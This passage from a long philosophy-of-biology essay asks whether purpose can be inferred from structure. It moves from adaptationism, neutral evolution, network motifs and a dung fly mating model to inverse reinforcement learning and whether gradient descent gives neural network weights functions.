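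This is a good reason to use optimality models, but not much of a reason to think that animals are optimal. Lewens quotes the biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith, who advised modellers to revise their assumptions when a prediction fails and then test the new predictions. They assumed that selection optimises, so their method did not test that claim. If modellers can keep changing the list of possible designs or the measure of success, they will probably find a model that fits eventually. The fit is then evidence about the model's details only if somebody checks them another way, such as by measuring how extra eggs affect the parents.

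In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith separates the empirical claim that selection is by far the most important cause in evolution from other commitments also called adaptationism, such as the advice to look for adaptations first. Dennett's defence of adaptationism mostly supports the advice. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick doubts that the claim and the advice can be separated so easily in practice, and argues that biologists who defend either one usually also assume that adaptation is the most important thing for evolutionary biology to explain.

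Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing the claim about the world by comparing a model that includes only selection with models that add other causes, such as chance. If the additions don't improve the predictions much, selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait. But Novick notes that a population might have needed a run of lucky events before selection could favour the trait. The selection-only model would still predict the outcome correctly, but it would leave out part of why the outcome was possible.

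### The same mistakes with machines

Lewens (2002) argued in *Adaptationism and Engineering* that inferring purpose from structure misleads us about artefacts for the same reasons it misleads us about organisms. If he is right, the trouble does not come from treating organisms like machines.

In his later book, Lewens imagines finding a rigid, flat structure on four poles, each ten feet high. Its shape would suit a stage for speeches, a shelter from rain or sun, a collector of solar energy or a helicopter pad. If the structure stands on an oil rig and has a large "H" painted on it, it is almost certainly a helicopter pad, but we are confident mostly because we know about oil rigs and what people paint on them. We use such knowledge so readily with familiar objects that we can easily think we inferred their function from their shape alone.

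A designer can also leave features that weren't chosen for any purpose. Lewens considers a painter who uses yellow instead of brown because the yellow was closer. A critic who assumes that every choice served the picture would look for an artistic reason and might find a very good one, even though it wasn't the painter's reason.

Lewens distinguishes two uses of reverse engineering that people often confuse. Dennett described engineers taking apart a rival company's product and asking why each wire was so heavy or what each extra component was for. If they only want to copy the product, it is useful to assume that every part does something, even if this is false, because they will then look for contributions they might have missed. Lewens calls this search for causal-role functions weak reverse-engineering, and it doesn't require a designer. A cancer researcher could use it by assuming that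 every part of a tumour's surroundings helps the cancer spread, and then testing each one.

Strong reverse-engineering tries to recover the problem that the designer or natural selection was solving. This is much riskier because different combinations of problems and constraints can produce the same structure.

Haufe (2008), in *Perverse Engineering*, went further and denied that reverse engineering can establish either that selection favoured a trait or why it did. He mainly objected to the assumption that all traits selected for a particular function share some nontrivial property. Traits that selection might favour because they prevent an animal from being eaten could include a thick shell, a bad taste, long legs and a habit of staying still. It is hard to think of anything informative that these share apart from the effect itself, so an anatomist has no general mark of "selected to avoid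 predators" to look for.

The obvious reply is that unrelated animals sometimes evolve similar solutions, as birds and insects did with wings. But Lewens points out that such resemblances may depend on other things the animals share, such as inherited features that make certain solutions possible. And even if every animal that needed to fly had wings, some wing-shaped structures might not have evolved for flight. Haufe's argument seems strongest against inferences from general appearance. It is weaker when a structure matches a precise, independently known requirement, as the Moon gears of the Antikythera mechanism do.

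### How a part can become necessary without improving anything

Removing a part to see whether the system fails does not always avoid these problems, because a system can depend on a part that nothing shaped to help it. The theory of constructive neutral evolution, which Arlin Stoltzfus named and developed in *On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution* (1999), explains how this can happen.

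Suppose protein A does its job alone. Then:

1. By chance, protein B sticks to A. This has no effect on how well A works.
2. B happens to hold A in the right shape. A mutation that would previously have ruined A is now harmless, as long as B is present.
3. Such a mutation occurs and spreads by luck.
4. A can no longer work without B, so selection now removes mutations that damage B.

The organism now needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and it does the job no better. More mutations of the same kind can deepen the dependence. The change is unlikely to reverse, because there may be many mutations that make A dependent and only a few that would restore its independence.

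A spare copy of a gene can make losses harmless in much the same way. Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues investigated a case in *Evolution of Increased Complexity in a Molecular Machine* (2012). Cells have a pump that moves hydrogen ions across membranes. Part of it is a ring of six protein pieces, which come in two types in most animals and three in fungi. The researchers inferred the sequence of the ancient protein from which two of the fungal types descend, made its gene and put it into yeast, where the protein could do the work of both descendants.

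The experiment showed that after the gene was duplicated, the proteins made by the two copies lost different abilities to fit against neighbouring pieces. Each could then occupy only some positions in the ring, so the yeast needed both. Single mutations were enough to reproduce the important losses. The extra part could therefore become indispensable without any new ability, though the experiment doesn't rule out every possible advantage of the three-part ring.

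Removing either protein from modern yeast breaks the pump, which is good evidence that each has a causal-role function. Selection also preserves both proteins, so each has what Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo call a maintenance function. But it would be a mistake to assume that the third type of piece must have improved the pump.

*Splendor and misery of adaptation* criticises starting with the question "what is it for?" and argues that researchers should begin with neutral evolution as their hypothesis. *Consciousness at sea* objects to treating by-product explanations as the default, because they need detailed evidence of how development links the by-product to the trait that selection favoured. A researcher shouldn't need to disprove every possible purpose before considering a neutral history, but the neutral history also needs evidence, and reconstructing the ancient protein is a good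 example of how to get it.

### Wiring patterns that looked like design principles

The same dispute arose over the wiring of cells and brains. In *Network Motifs* (2002), Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues counted small patterns of connections in several networks. One was the feed-forward loop, in which X affects Y, and both X and Y affect Z. They found 40 of these loops in a network of genes that control one another in *E. coli*. When they rewired the network at random, keeping the number of connections into and out of each gene the same, it had about seven on average.

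They called unusually common patterns "motifs" and suggested that these were basic building blocks. The feed-forward loop has a plausible use. If Z needs both X and Y, a brief signal from X will end before enough Y has accumulated, so Z responds only to lasting signals. Alon's group later measured this sort of delay in living bacteria, which supports the claim that some of these loops filter out brief signals.

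But an excess over a random network is evidence of selection only if the random network allows for everything else that could produce the excess. Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), commenting on the motif research, objected that neurons tend to connect to nearby neurons, while the rewired networks ignored distance. The team built an artificial network in which nearby points on a grid were more likely to connect. It had no task and no history of selection, yet it contained an excess of motifs. If X is near Y and Y is near Z, then X is often near Z, so triangles of connections are common.

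Shalev Itzkovitz and Alon answered part of this criticism in 2005. The three connections in a triangle can be arranged in eight ways, two of which form circular loops and six of which form feed-forward loops. If the connections point in random directions, geometry alone should therefore produce one circular loop for every three feed-forward loops. They found that simple geometric models of this kind could not fully account for the motifs in many real networks, including networks of neurons.

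In *Are Network Motifs the Spandrels of Cellular Complexity?* (2006), Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued that motifs can also become common through gene duplication and mutation, without selection for the motifs themselves. Genomes grow partly by duplicating genes, and a new copy begins with the connections of the original. If the gene for Z in a feed-forward loop is duplicated, X and Y initially control both copies, which makes two loops. Later mutations remove or change some connections.

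The evidence from evolutionary history is mixed. Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner reported in 2003 that many such circuits in *E. coli* and yeast had evolved independently rather than by duplication of a few ancestral circuits, which is some evidence that they are useful. But in 2005 Aurélien Mazurie and colleagues compared related species of yeast and found no particular evolutionary pressure to preserve the motifs' patterns of interaction. So experiments can show that a particular loop filters signals even if the network has so many loops mainly because of how it grew.

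### Why a plausible purpose is weak evidence

Gould and Lewontin retell a story about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who visited Francis Galton's laboratory to have his fingerprints taken. Galton described how researchers had examined unborn children to find out how the ridges form. Spencer said they should instead start with the purpose of the ridges and work backwards. He decided that the ridges protected the delicate openings of the sweat glands on either side. Galton then told him that the openings are on top of the ridges.

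Spencer's explanation seemed good because it connected a structure to a need, but people can usually make such a connection whether or not it is true. Suppose an ingenious person could think of a plausible purpose for 95% of the parts that have one and 90% of the parts that don't. Thinking of a purpose would then multiply the odds that a part has one by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

Psychologists have found that people also readily accept such explanations. Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were correct explanations. Some students had about three seconds for each statement, some had a little longer and others had no time limit. Those under time pressure accepted more unwarranted explanations based on purpose, such as that the Sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. They did not accept more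 false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes. Without this comparison, the result might only show that people make more mistakes when they hurry.

Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) then tested physical scientists from leading American universities in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations than undergraduates did, but they too accepted more when they had to answer quickly. Rottman and colleagues later found a similar tendency among adults in China, so the tendency doesn't seem to depend entirely on a Western religious background.

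It is less clear what the participants meant. Bethany Ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin argued in 2013 that people may accept such statements because the statements describe real relationships between living things and their surroundings, not because people think somebody designed nature. Someone who accepts the statement about the Sun may mainly mean that life needs warmth. A hurried judgement about one sentence also differs from a biologist's considered view of an organ. Still, the experiments give some reason to distrust the feeling that a purpose is obvious.

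A plausible purpose can also turn out to be right. Dark peppered moths became more common in polluted parts of England from the late 1840s, and the natural explanation was that they were better hidden on darkened trees. Experiments seemed to confirm that birds ate the more visible moths. But Lewens points out that many experimenters had glued moths to tree trunks, although the moths usually rest underneath branches, and that people had judged the camouflage by eye, although birds see colours differently. Michael Majerus later released nearly 5,000 moths over six years at an unpolluted site, in more natural resting positions, and found that birds ate proportionately more of the dark ones. In 2018 Olivia Walton and Martin Stevens used models of bird vision to show that pale moths match lichen-covered bark better than dark moths do, to birds as well as to people.

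## What if the system is only good enough?

An observer can be right about the goal a process shaped a part for and still be wrong about the part's details. Premise 2 is that the parts serve the goal *well*. People who predict a structure from a purpose usually make the stronger assumption that the parts serve it optimally, but many processes stop before reaching an optimum.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word **satisficing** in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". A person who satisfices sets a standard, looks through the alternatives and accepts one that meets it, without checking whether a better one exists. Simon thought people often have to satisfice, because finding the best option can take information they don't have or more calculation than anyone could do.

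Suppose an engineer needs a motor that can lift 50 kg and orders the first suitable one in a catalogue, which happens to lift 80 kg. Someone who later takes the machine apart can correctly conclude that the motor is for lifting, but will be misled if they look for an 80 kg load. The choice of motor depended on the engineer's standard and the order of the catalogue, and nobody could work out either from the goal.

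### How much the goal tells us about the details

Simon's chooser treats every option above the threshold as equally acceptable. A more flexible model makes better designs more likely without making the best one certain:

P(*s*) = exp(*b* × *u*(*s*)) / *Z*

The formula gives each possible design *s* the probability exp(*b* × *u*(*s*)) / *Z*, where *u*(*s*) is the design's usefulness for the goal and *b* is the strength of optimisation. *Z* is the sum of exp(*b* × *u*(*s*)) over all the designs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every design is equally likely when *b* is 0, however useless it is, and the best design is almost certain when *b* is very large. In between, the formula gives the most random distribution with a given average usefulness. *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues, 2021) applied this formula to nerve cells.

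Imagine 1,000 possible designs. One has a usefulness of 10, another 99 have a usefulness of 9, and the other 900 are useless, at 0. The chance of getting each kind is:

| Strength of optimisation | The best design | One of the 99 nearly best | One of the 900 useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| *b* = 1 | 2.7% | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| *b* = 5 | 60% | 40% | almost 0% |

At *b* = 1, the system almost certainly works, but somebody who expects to find the best design will be wrong about 97% of the time. The best design is more likely than any one of its 99 rivals, but it is more likely than all of them together only when *b* times the difference in usefulness is greater than the natural logarithm of the number of rivals. That logarithm is about 4.6 for 99 rivals and about 13.8 for a million. So if a complicated system could do its job almost equally well in a great many ways,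 its details are hard to predict from the job. Neural networks, for example, can learn different algorithms for the same task.

We also learn little about *b* from seeing that the system works, because systems work 99.9% of the time at *b* = 1 and practically always at *b* = 5. Finding the best design would be much more informative, since it is about 22 times as likely at *b* = 5 as at *b* = 1. The Moon gears of the Antikythera mechanism were good evidence partly because the nearest alternatives were so much worse.

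### How close to optimal are nerve cells?

Młynarski and colleagues used the formula in reverse to estimate the strength of optimisation from real measurements. The value of *b* means little by itself because it depends on the units of usefulness, so they converted it to a score on which 0 is the average for a random design and 1 is the best possible.

The researchers first examined 250 cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Each cell responds to a particular pattern of light and dark in a small part of the visual field. According to one theory, these patterns make the responses *sparse*, so that a cell is nearly silent most of the time and responds strongly to only a few scenes, which may save energy. The researchers generated a million random patterns and tested whether each real cell's pattern produced sparser responses than 95% of them. Of the 250 cells, 204 passed this test and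 46 failed.

The cells scored 0.69 as a group, but one cluster of 135 cells scored 0.94, another 95 cells scored 0.52, and the last 20 scored about zero. The low-scoring cells might have some other job or face constraints that the theory leaves out. The population might also be well designed as a whole, even though some individual cells are not as sparse as they could be. For these reasons, Młynarski and colleagues presented the analysis as a demonstration of their method rather than a conclusion about the visual cortex.

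Even when the score is high, the details of the design can vary a lot. In the example with 1,000 designs, *b* = 1 gives a score of about 0.89, but the best design appears less than 3% of the time.

The score also depends on which goal the researcher tests. Młynarski and colleagues analysed 117 rat retinal cells and found a score of 0.85 for *predictive coding*, in which a cell signals the difference between the present light and the light expected from the recent past. The same cells scored worse than random designs when the goal was to convey as much information as possible about the light at each instant. A researcher who had considered only the second goal might have concluded that the retina was badly made.

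In the worm *C. elegans*, Młynarski and colleagues found that the positions of 126 neurons scored above 0.9 for keeping the connections to muscles short. They also used the worm to estimate how quickly the penalty for a connection rises with its length, because the theory didn't determine this. They warned that the more flexible the measure of usefulness, the easier it is to claim that a system is optimal. With no restrictions on the measure, a researcher would be assuming that the system is optimal and working out what it must be optimal for.

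### Working out the goal from an imperfect system

Computer scientists deliberately do something similar in **inverse reinforcement learning**, where an algorithm tries to infer an agent's *reward function* from its behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the agent values it. The usual methods assume that the agent chooses the best actions, apart from random slips, but people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person's goals without already knowing how rational the person is.

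They described an agent by a reward function *R* and a **planner** *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Imagine a chess player who always loses as quickly as possible. At least three explanations fit:

- The player wants to lose (*R*) and is perfectly rational.
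- The player wants to win (−*R*) and is perfectly *anti*-rational, always choosing the worst move for that goal.
- The player wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for which move to make in each position.

Watching more games can't help, because the three players would all make the same move in any given position. Armstrong and Mindermann found that the problem remains even if the observer knows the entire policy. Every reward function is compatible with that policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same moves.

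The natural response is that the second and third explanations are silly, and that we should prefer a simpler one. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't do what we want here. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any program that produces a compatible planner and reward can also produce the policy with a little extra code, by applying the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
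2. A planner that ignores the reward is just the policy with a little extra code. So this pair is about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. So the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

They also argued that the explanation we would consider reasonable is probably *more* complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for something, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what people want would have to include such facts. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational, so the account would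 depend partly on who was judging.

Armstrong and Mindermann presented this last claim as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the correct explanation had a very short name. But they would need to know the correct explanation first, so this doesn't seem to help much.

The same difficulty arises when we reason from a system's goal to its parts. If a part doesn't suit the supposed goal, the system might have a different goal, or it might serve the supposed goal badly. The structure can rule out some combinations of goal and design quality, but we need some other reason to choose among the rest.

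Looking inside the agent may help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, a very strong hand, and could lose only if Bob held both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She might want the money, and call because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has them. These opposite goals lead to the same action.

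If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when the estimate was high or low. However, this helps only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really stands for that probability. Nobody labels the variables in a brain, so an investigator would have to establish what the parts represent before using them to infer the goal. (Several circuits may also fit the same behaviour of a neural network, which makes this harder.)

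The alternative is to add assumptions that we can't infer from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They describe several attempts. Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people have known biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated these biases together with the preferences. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan added biases that arise when people divide a plan into smaller plans. Another early method started with a planner that was rational except for random mistakes, then adjusted it to fit someone who made systematic ones.

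These assumptions help because they exclude most of the silly explanations, but they can also exclude the right one. If a person has a bias that isn't on the list, the algorithm may treat the resulting mistakes as evidence of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people agree about one another's goals as often as they do because they share such assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

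### Why natural selection might not stop at good enough

Biologists have a better starting point than the person watching the chess player, because they know roughly what the goal is from evolutionary theory. Selection favours traits that increase reproduction. Biologists still have to work out how close organisms come to the best available way of increasing it, and the biologist Richard Dawkins thinks they often come very close.

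*Richard Dawkins on reverse engineering evolution's optimal beauty* (2024) bases much of its case on evolutionary arms races. If lions become faster, they will catch antelopes that used to escape, and selection will favour faster antelopes, which in turn favours faster lions. A speed that was good enough for an antelope's ancestors may not be good enough now.

This is a strong objection to comparing selection with satisficing, because Simon's chooser stops searching once it finds something acceptable, while selection can continue as long as some individuals leave more descendants than others. Dawkins also points out that antelopes could run faster if they put more resources into their legs, but they would then have less for other things, such as producing milk. So an antelope whose legs are slower than they could be may still be about as good overall as it could be.

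But the argument is stronger for some traits than for others. Dawkins acknowledges that adaptations to drought or cold tend to be simpler, because the climate doesn't evolve in response.

Dawkins is less convincing about internal anatomy. A surgeon assured him that the inside of an animal, which looks like a mess to an untrained eye, is beautifully organised, and Dawkins argues that selection would hardly perfect the outside of an animal and then stop at the skin. Selection does act on internal organs, but it acts on each detail only as strongly as that detail affects reproduction. Dawkins accepts that it may make no difference to a finished arm whether a vein passes over or under a nerve, but he conjectures that changing the route would disrupt the development of the embryo and do more harm than any improvement could make up for.

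If he is right, selection has given the vein the best available route, but that route does nothing for the adult arm. So even when a structure is optimal, we can't always infer the purpose of each detail from its finished form.

Dawkins is more cautious in *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter that lists reasons why organisms fall short of the best design, including delays in adapting to new conditions and a lack of the necessary genetic variation. Like Dennett, he defends adaptationist reasoning as a guide to which hypotheses to test first.

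The optimality assumption is most plausible for traits that strongly and directly affect reproduction. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, suggest that this is why people who build optimality models like to study feeding and sex ratios, where they can reasonably expect selection to overcome genetic and developmental obstacles. The time an animal spends mating is another good candidate.

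### How long should a dung fly mate?

Yellow dung flies gather at fresh cow droppings, where the females lay their eggs. Most females arrive carrying sperm from earlier matings. A male who mates with one displaces some of this sperm, then guards her from other males while she lays. The longer he mates, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. He also loses time he could spend finding another female.

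In research that he began in the 1960s, Geoff Parker worked out when a male should stop. Let *G*(*t*) be the number of eggs that the male fertilises by mating for *t* minutes, and let *T* be the time he spends finding and guarding each female. If selection maximises his fertilised eggs per minute, it should maximise

*G*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*).

The maximum occurs when

*G*′(*t*) = *G*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*),

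where *G*′(*t*) is the rate at which he is still gaining eggs. In other words, he should leave when the gain from one more minute falls to his average gain over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. Ecologists call this the marginal value theorem.

To measure *G*, Parker needed to know which male had fertilised which eggs, but genetic markers were not available. *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, his own account of the work, describes how he exposed some males to radiation. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but the eggs didn't hatch. He mated females with both an irradiated male and a normal one, then estimated each male's share from the number of eggs that hatched. The last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the remaining eggs on average. Parker took the search and guarding times from field observations.

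The model predicted that males should mate for 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports an observed average of about 36. The prediction was similar in a version of the model that let one male's best strategy depend on what other males do.

This result is impressive because Parker measured the costs and benefits separately and didn't adjust them to match the mating time. But one close prediction is only moderately strong evidence of optimisation. Suppose that, without optimisation, the average mating time was equally likely to be anything from 5 to 125 minutes. It would have a one in ten chance of falling within six minutes of the prediction, so the result would increase the odds in favour of optimisation by a factor of ten at most.

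The six-minute difference might also matter very little to the flies. Suppose that a male fertilises 80% of the eggs after 36 minutes, that his gains level off exponentially, and that 42 minutes is the best time. By a rough calculation, a male who stops at 36 minutes fertilises less than 1% fewer eggs per minute than he would at the best time. Any mating time from about 36 to 50 minutes comes within 1% of the best rate, so all of these times serve the goal well, like the 99 nearly best designs. Selection can act on differences this small in a large population, but only slowly, and chance can easily interfere.

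### Did the near miss confirm the model?

In this case, a defender of the model would be right that 36 is close to 42, and a critic would also be right that the difference means something is missing.

Simmons (2026), in *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa*, explains that Parker had treated the female as a passive container where incoming sperm displaced old sperm at a constant rate. Simmons and his colleagues later gave males different radioactive labels and traced their sperm. They found that a male puts his sperm into a chamber called the bursa, and the female's ducts then move it much more slowly into the organs where she stores it. Parker and Simmons built a model that included the female's role, and it predicted the observed mating time much better.

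The original model came within six minutes of the right answer even though it was wrong about what the female's ducts do. It predicted the behaviour fairly well from the goal, but that was poor evidence about the parts.

The labelled sperm and microscope studies of the flies' tissues provided independent evidence for this mechanism. Without such evidence, adding a mechanism whenever a prediction fails would be much like the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised. Adding this one also corrected a different error. Small males mate for longer than large ones, partly because they transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find another female. Simmons and colleagues report that the passive model predicted this pattern well except for very small males, whose predicted mating times were much too long. A simulation that included the female's ducts came close to the observed times for males of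 all sizes.

The newer model also predicted how much longer males should mate with larger females, who carry more eggs. A male who takes over a female that has already laid some of her eggs mates for longer if she has more left, again roughly as predicted. These results are considerably better evidence of optimisation than the original near miss, because a model that got the average right by chance would be unlikely to get all these differences right too.

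Results like Parker's don't tell us how common such optimisation is. Parker chose a behaviour with an obvious connection to reproduction and downsides he could measure in minutes, and most traits are much harder to study this way. The philosopher Zhang argues that it is virtually impossible to test the general claim about the importance of selection without being arbitrary. It is unclear, for example, what would count as a representative sample of traits.

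Even for dung flies, some predictions are flexible. In experiments without dung, matings last about 10% longer. Simmons and colleagues explain that the model predicts *shorter* matings away from dung if every male is equally likely to meet virgin females in both places, because a female will probably mate again before she lays. But if some males specialise in searching away from dung, they may take longer to find each female, which would make longer matings worthwhile. Researchers would need to find out separately how the males divide their time before using this result as evidence for the model.

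## Does training give the parts of a neural network functions?

Parker could predict how long a dung fly mates because he knew roughly what natural selection favours. Neural network researchers seem to be in an even better position. Engineers wrote down the training loss as a formula, so premise 1, that the whole has a goal, should be easy to check. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can also record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. Amundson and Lauder thought biologists could almost never recover the comparable history of selection on a particular structure.

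However, we can learn from the formula only what training adjusted the weights for. People who ask what a part is for are often asking about a different goal.

### Which goal does the network have?

A large language model usually goes through at least two stages of training. It first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then **fine-tune** it, which means training the same weights further with different examples or a different measure of success, such as whether people prefer the model's answers. So there are at least four candidates for the goal: predicting text, the fine-tuning objective, the task a researcher has chosen to study, and whatever the user wants.

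A component of a language model might respond to spelling mistakes by making the model expect more of them. This would help the model predict text, because a writer who has made three mistakes will probably make a fourth. Fine-tuning for polished answers might weaken the component, since imitating mistakes would make the answers worse. If a researcher studied only correctly spelled sentences, the component would seem to do nothing. A user who wanted a letter proofread would benefit from a model that detects mistakes but not from one that imitates them.

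Only the first two goals affected the weights, so only they can help explain, in the selected-effect sense, why the component is there. The researcher's task and the user's purpose can still give the component a causal-role function.

Even the training goal can be described too narrowly. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* discusses scientists who train a network on a task and use it as a model of how the brain does it. Telling zebras from tigers helped our ancestors survive, but evolution didn't optimise that ability separately from the rest of vision. A network trained only to separate zebras from tigers might call everything black and white a zebra. People can't rely on colour alone, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

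Elber-Dorozko was writing about brains, but the warning also applies to parts of neural networks. GPT-2's negative name mover heads, for example, looked like obstacles when researchers judged them by the naming task alone. Elber-Dorozko compares a similar mistake to explaining a light bulb as a device for producing heat. A radiator would be a reasonable design for producing heat, but that design wouldn't explain why a bulb has a thin wire inside a glass case.

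There is no obvious rule for how broadly to describe the goal. "Predict the next word" and "predict the next word in sentences about gifts" both describe something that training rewarded. Elber-Dorozko accepts that the same problem in biology has no clear answer.

The choice can also affect what we think a part represents. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a function-based theory of meaning to word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. He argues that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "Paris" carries information about how people use the word, even if a user wants to learn about the city.

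### A network with two weights

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random starting weights to variation in a population, and gradient descent to a force that selects useful patterns.

**Weight decay**, a common addition to gradient descent, makes the comparison more tempting. At every step, the computer also shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its value:

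new weight = old weight − step size × slope − decay rate × old weight

A weight that does nothing to lower the loss will gradually fade, while a useful one can hold its value.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two weights, *u* and *v*. Its output is

*y* = *u* × *x*₁ + *v* × *x*₂.

In every training example, *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 and the correct output is 2. The loss is (*y* − 2)². Suppose the random starting values are *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.7, the step size is 0.1, and there is no weight decay at first. Then:

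- The slope for *u* is 2(*y* − 2)*x*₁ = 2 × (0.5 − 2) × 1 = −3, so *u* rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
- The slope for *v* is 2(*y* − 2)*x*₂ = 2 × (0.5 − 2) × 0 = 0, so *v* stays at 0.7.

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between *u* and 2. After 20 steps *u* is about 1.98, and *v* is still 0.7. It seems natural to say that *u* has its value because of what it does for the output, while *v* kept its starting value.

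If weight decay also removes 1% of each weight per step, *v* falls below 0.005 after 500 steps, while *u* settles at about 1.90, where the decay balances the push from the loss. This looks a lot like the maintenance functions that Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo described in genomes, since *u* would decay if it stopped being useful.

Weight decay can be much slower in practice. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.00003 per step, both realistic for a language model, an idle weight would take about 23,000 steps to lose half its value. So some idle weights could survive training.

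We can't tell which weights are idle from the slope at the end of training. Without decay, the slope for *u* also approaches zero as the output approaches 2. But setting *u* to zero would raise the loss from almost nothing to 4, while setting *v* to zero would have no effect.

Ignoring *v* could still be a mistake. If someone later runs the network on an example where *x*₂ is 1, *v* will add 0.7 to the output. A person who sees only this example might look for the purpose of the extra 0.7, although it is a random starting value that training never changed.

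### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce, but a neural network's weights don't reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that reproduction isn't necessary for a part to have a function. On his account, a part's function is the activity that caused it to be reproduced *or retained* more successfully than others in a population.

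Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most of the cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If they cover both eyes, the cells keep their ability to respond to either. The researchers inferred that disuse alone did not explain the loss, and that the active connections from the open eye had driven out the others. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, because doing so explains why they survived when competing synapses did not.

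The philosopher Nicholas Shea also accepts that learning can establish functions. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk description from Umeå University, credits his 2018 work with some success in applying function-based theories of representation to artificial networks.

Garson requires competition or cooperation within the population because he doesn't want to attribute functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. He argues that the rocks aren't a population in the relevant sense because the survival of one doesn't depend on the survival of the others. For a similar reason, he denies that new functions arise merely because cells that are active together strengthen their connections.

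In the two-weight network, the changes in *u* don't affect what happens to *v*, and the decay of *v* is the kind of wasting through disuse that the kitten experiment ruled out. So even *u*, which seemed to be the ideal case, may have no function by Garson's test.

Larger networks do have something closer to competition. Suppose that two paths contribute to the same output, each through two weights that multiply together:

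*y* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

The correct output is again 2. Both weights in the first path start at 0.1, and both in the second start at 0.01. At every step, gradient descent multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the first path's contribution stays 100 times as large as the second's. After training, the first path contributes about 1.98 and the second about 0.02. Without the first path, the second would have grown until it contributed the full 2, so the success of one path does hold back the other.

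But unlike the losing synapses, the second path doesn't disappear. The two paths do the same job, and the first wins only because it started out larger. The first path's usefulness explains why it grew, but not why it grew instead of the second. Garson also intended his theory for biological functions, not for artefacts, so he isn't committed to any view about neural networks.

In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) takes a stricter view, arguing that selection requires repeated cycles in which some variants are copied more than others, and that many kinds of learning don't work this way. In ordinary gradient descent, each set of weights has just one successor. The computer calculates which small change would help, without building a population of slightly different networks and discarding the worse ones. Simon and colleagues compare the process to mechanics, with the slopes acting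 as forces that move the weights towards a resting point. A ball rolling into a valley also reaches a low point without being selected.

Developers sometimes select among whole networks. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues tried various architectures for recognising objects and kept the one that performed best. This kind of selection could give a selected-effect function to a feature of the architecture, such as the number of layers, but we can't learn much from it about any particular weight.

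An item might instead get its function from the device that made it, as Millikan proposed. Engineers designed the training program to lower the loss by adjusting weights, so perhaps the adjusted weights inherit that function. This avoids the problem of reproduction, but it gives every part much the same very general function, so we couldn't use it to say that one head's function is to detect repeated names and another's is to copy them. It might also imply that a useless part is failing to lower the loss, as a diseased heart fails to pump, when it would be more natural to say that the part never had a function.

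Whether gradient descent counts as selection may matter less than what it explains. Premise 2 requires only that the process shapes parts to serve the goal well, and *u* clearly reached its final value because of its effect on the loss. It is harder to say how far this holds for parts larger than a single weight.

### Which parts get the credit?

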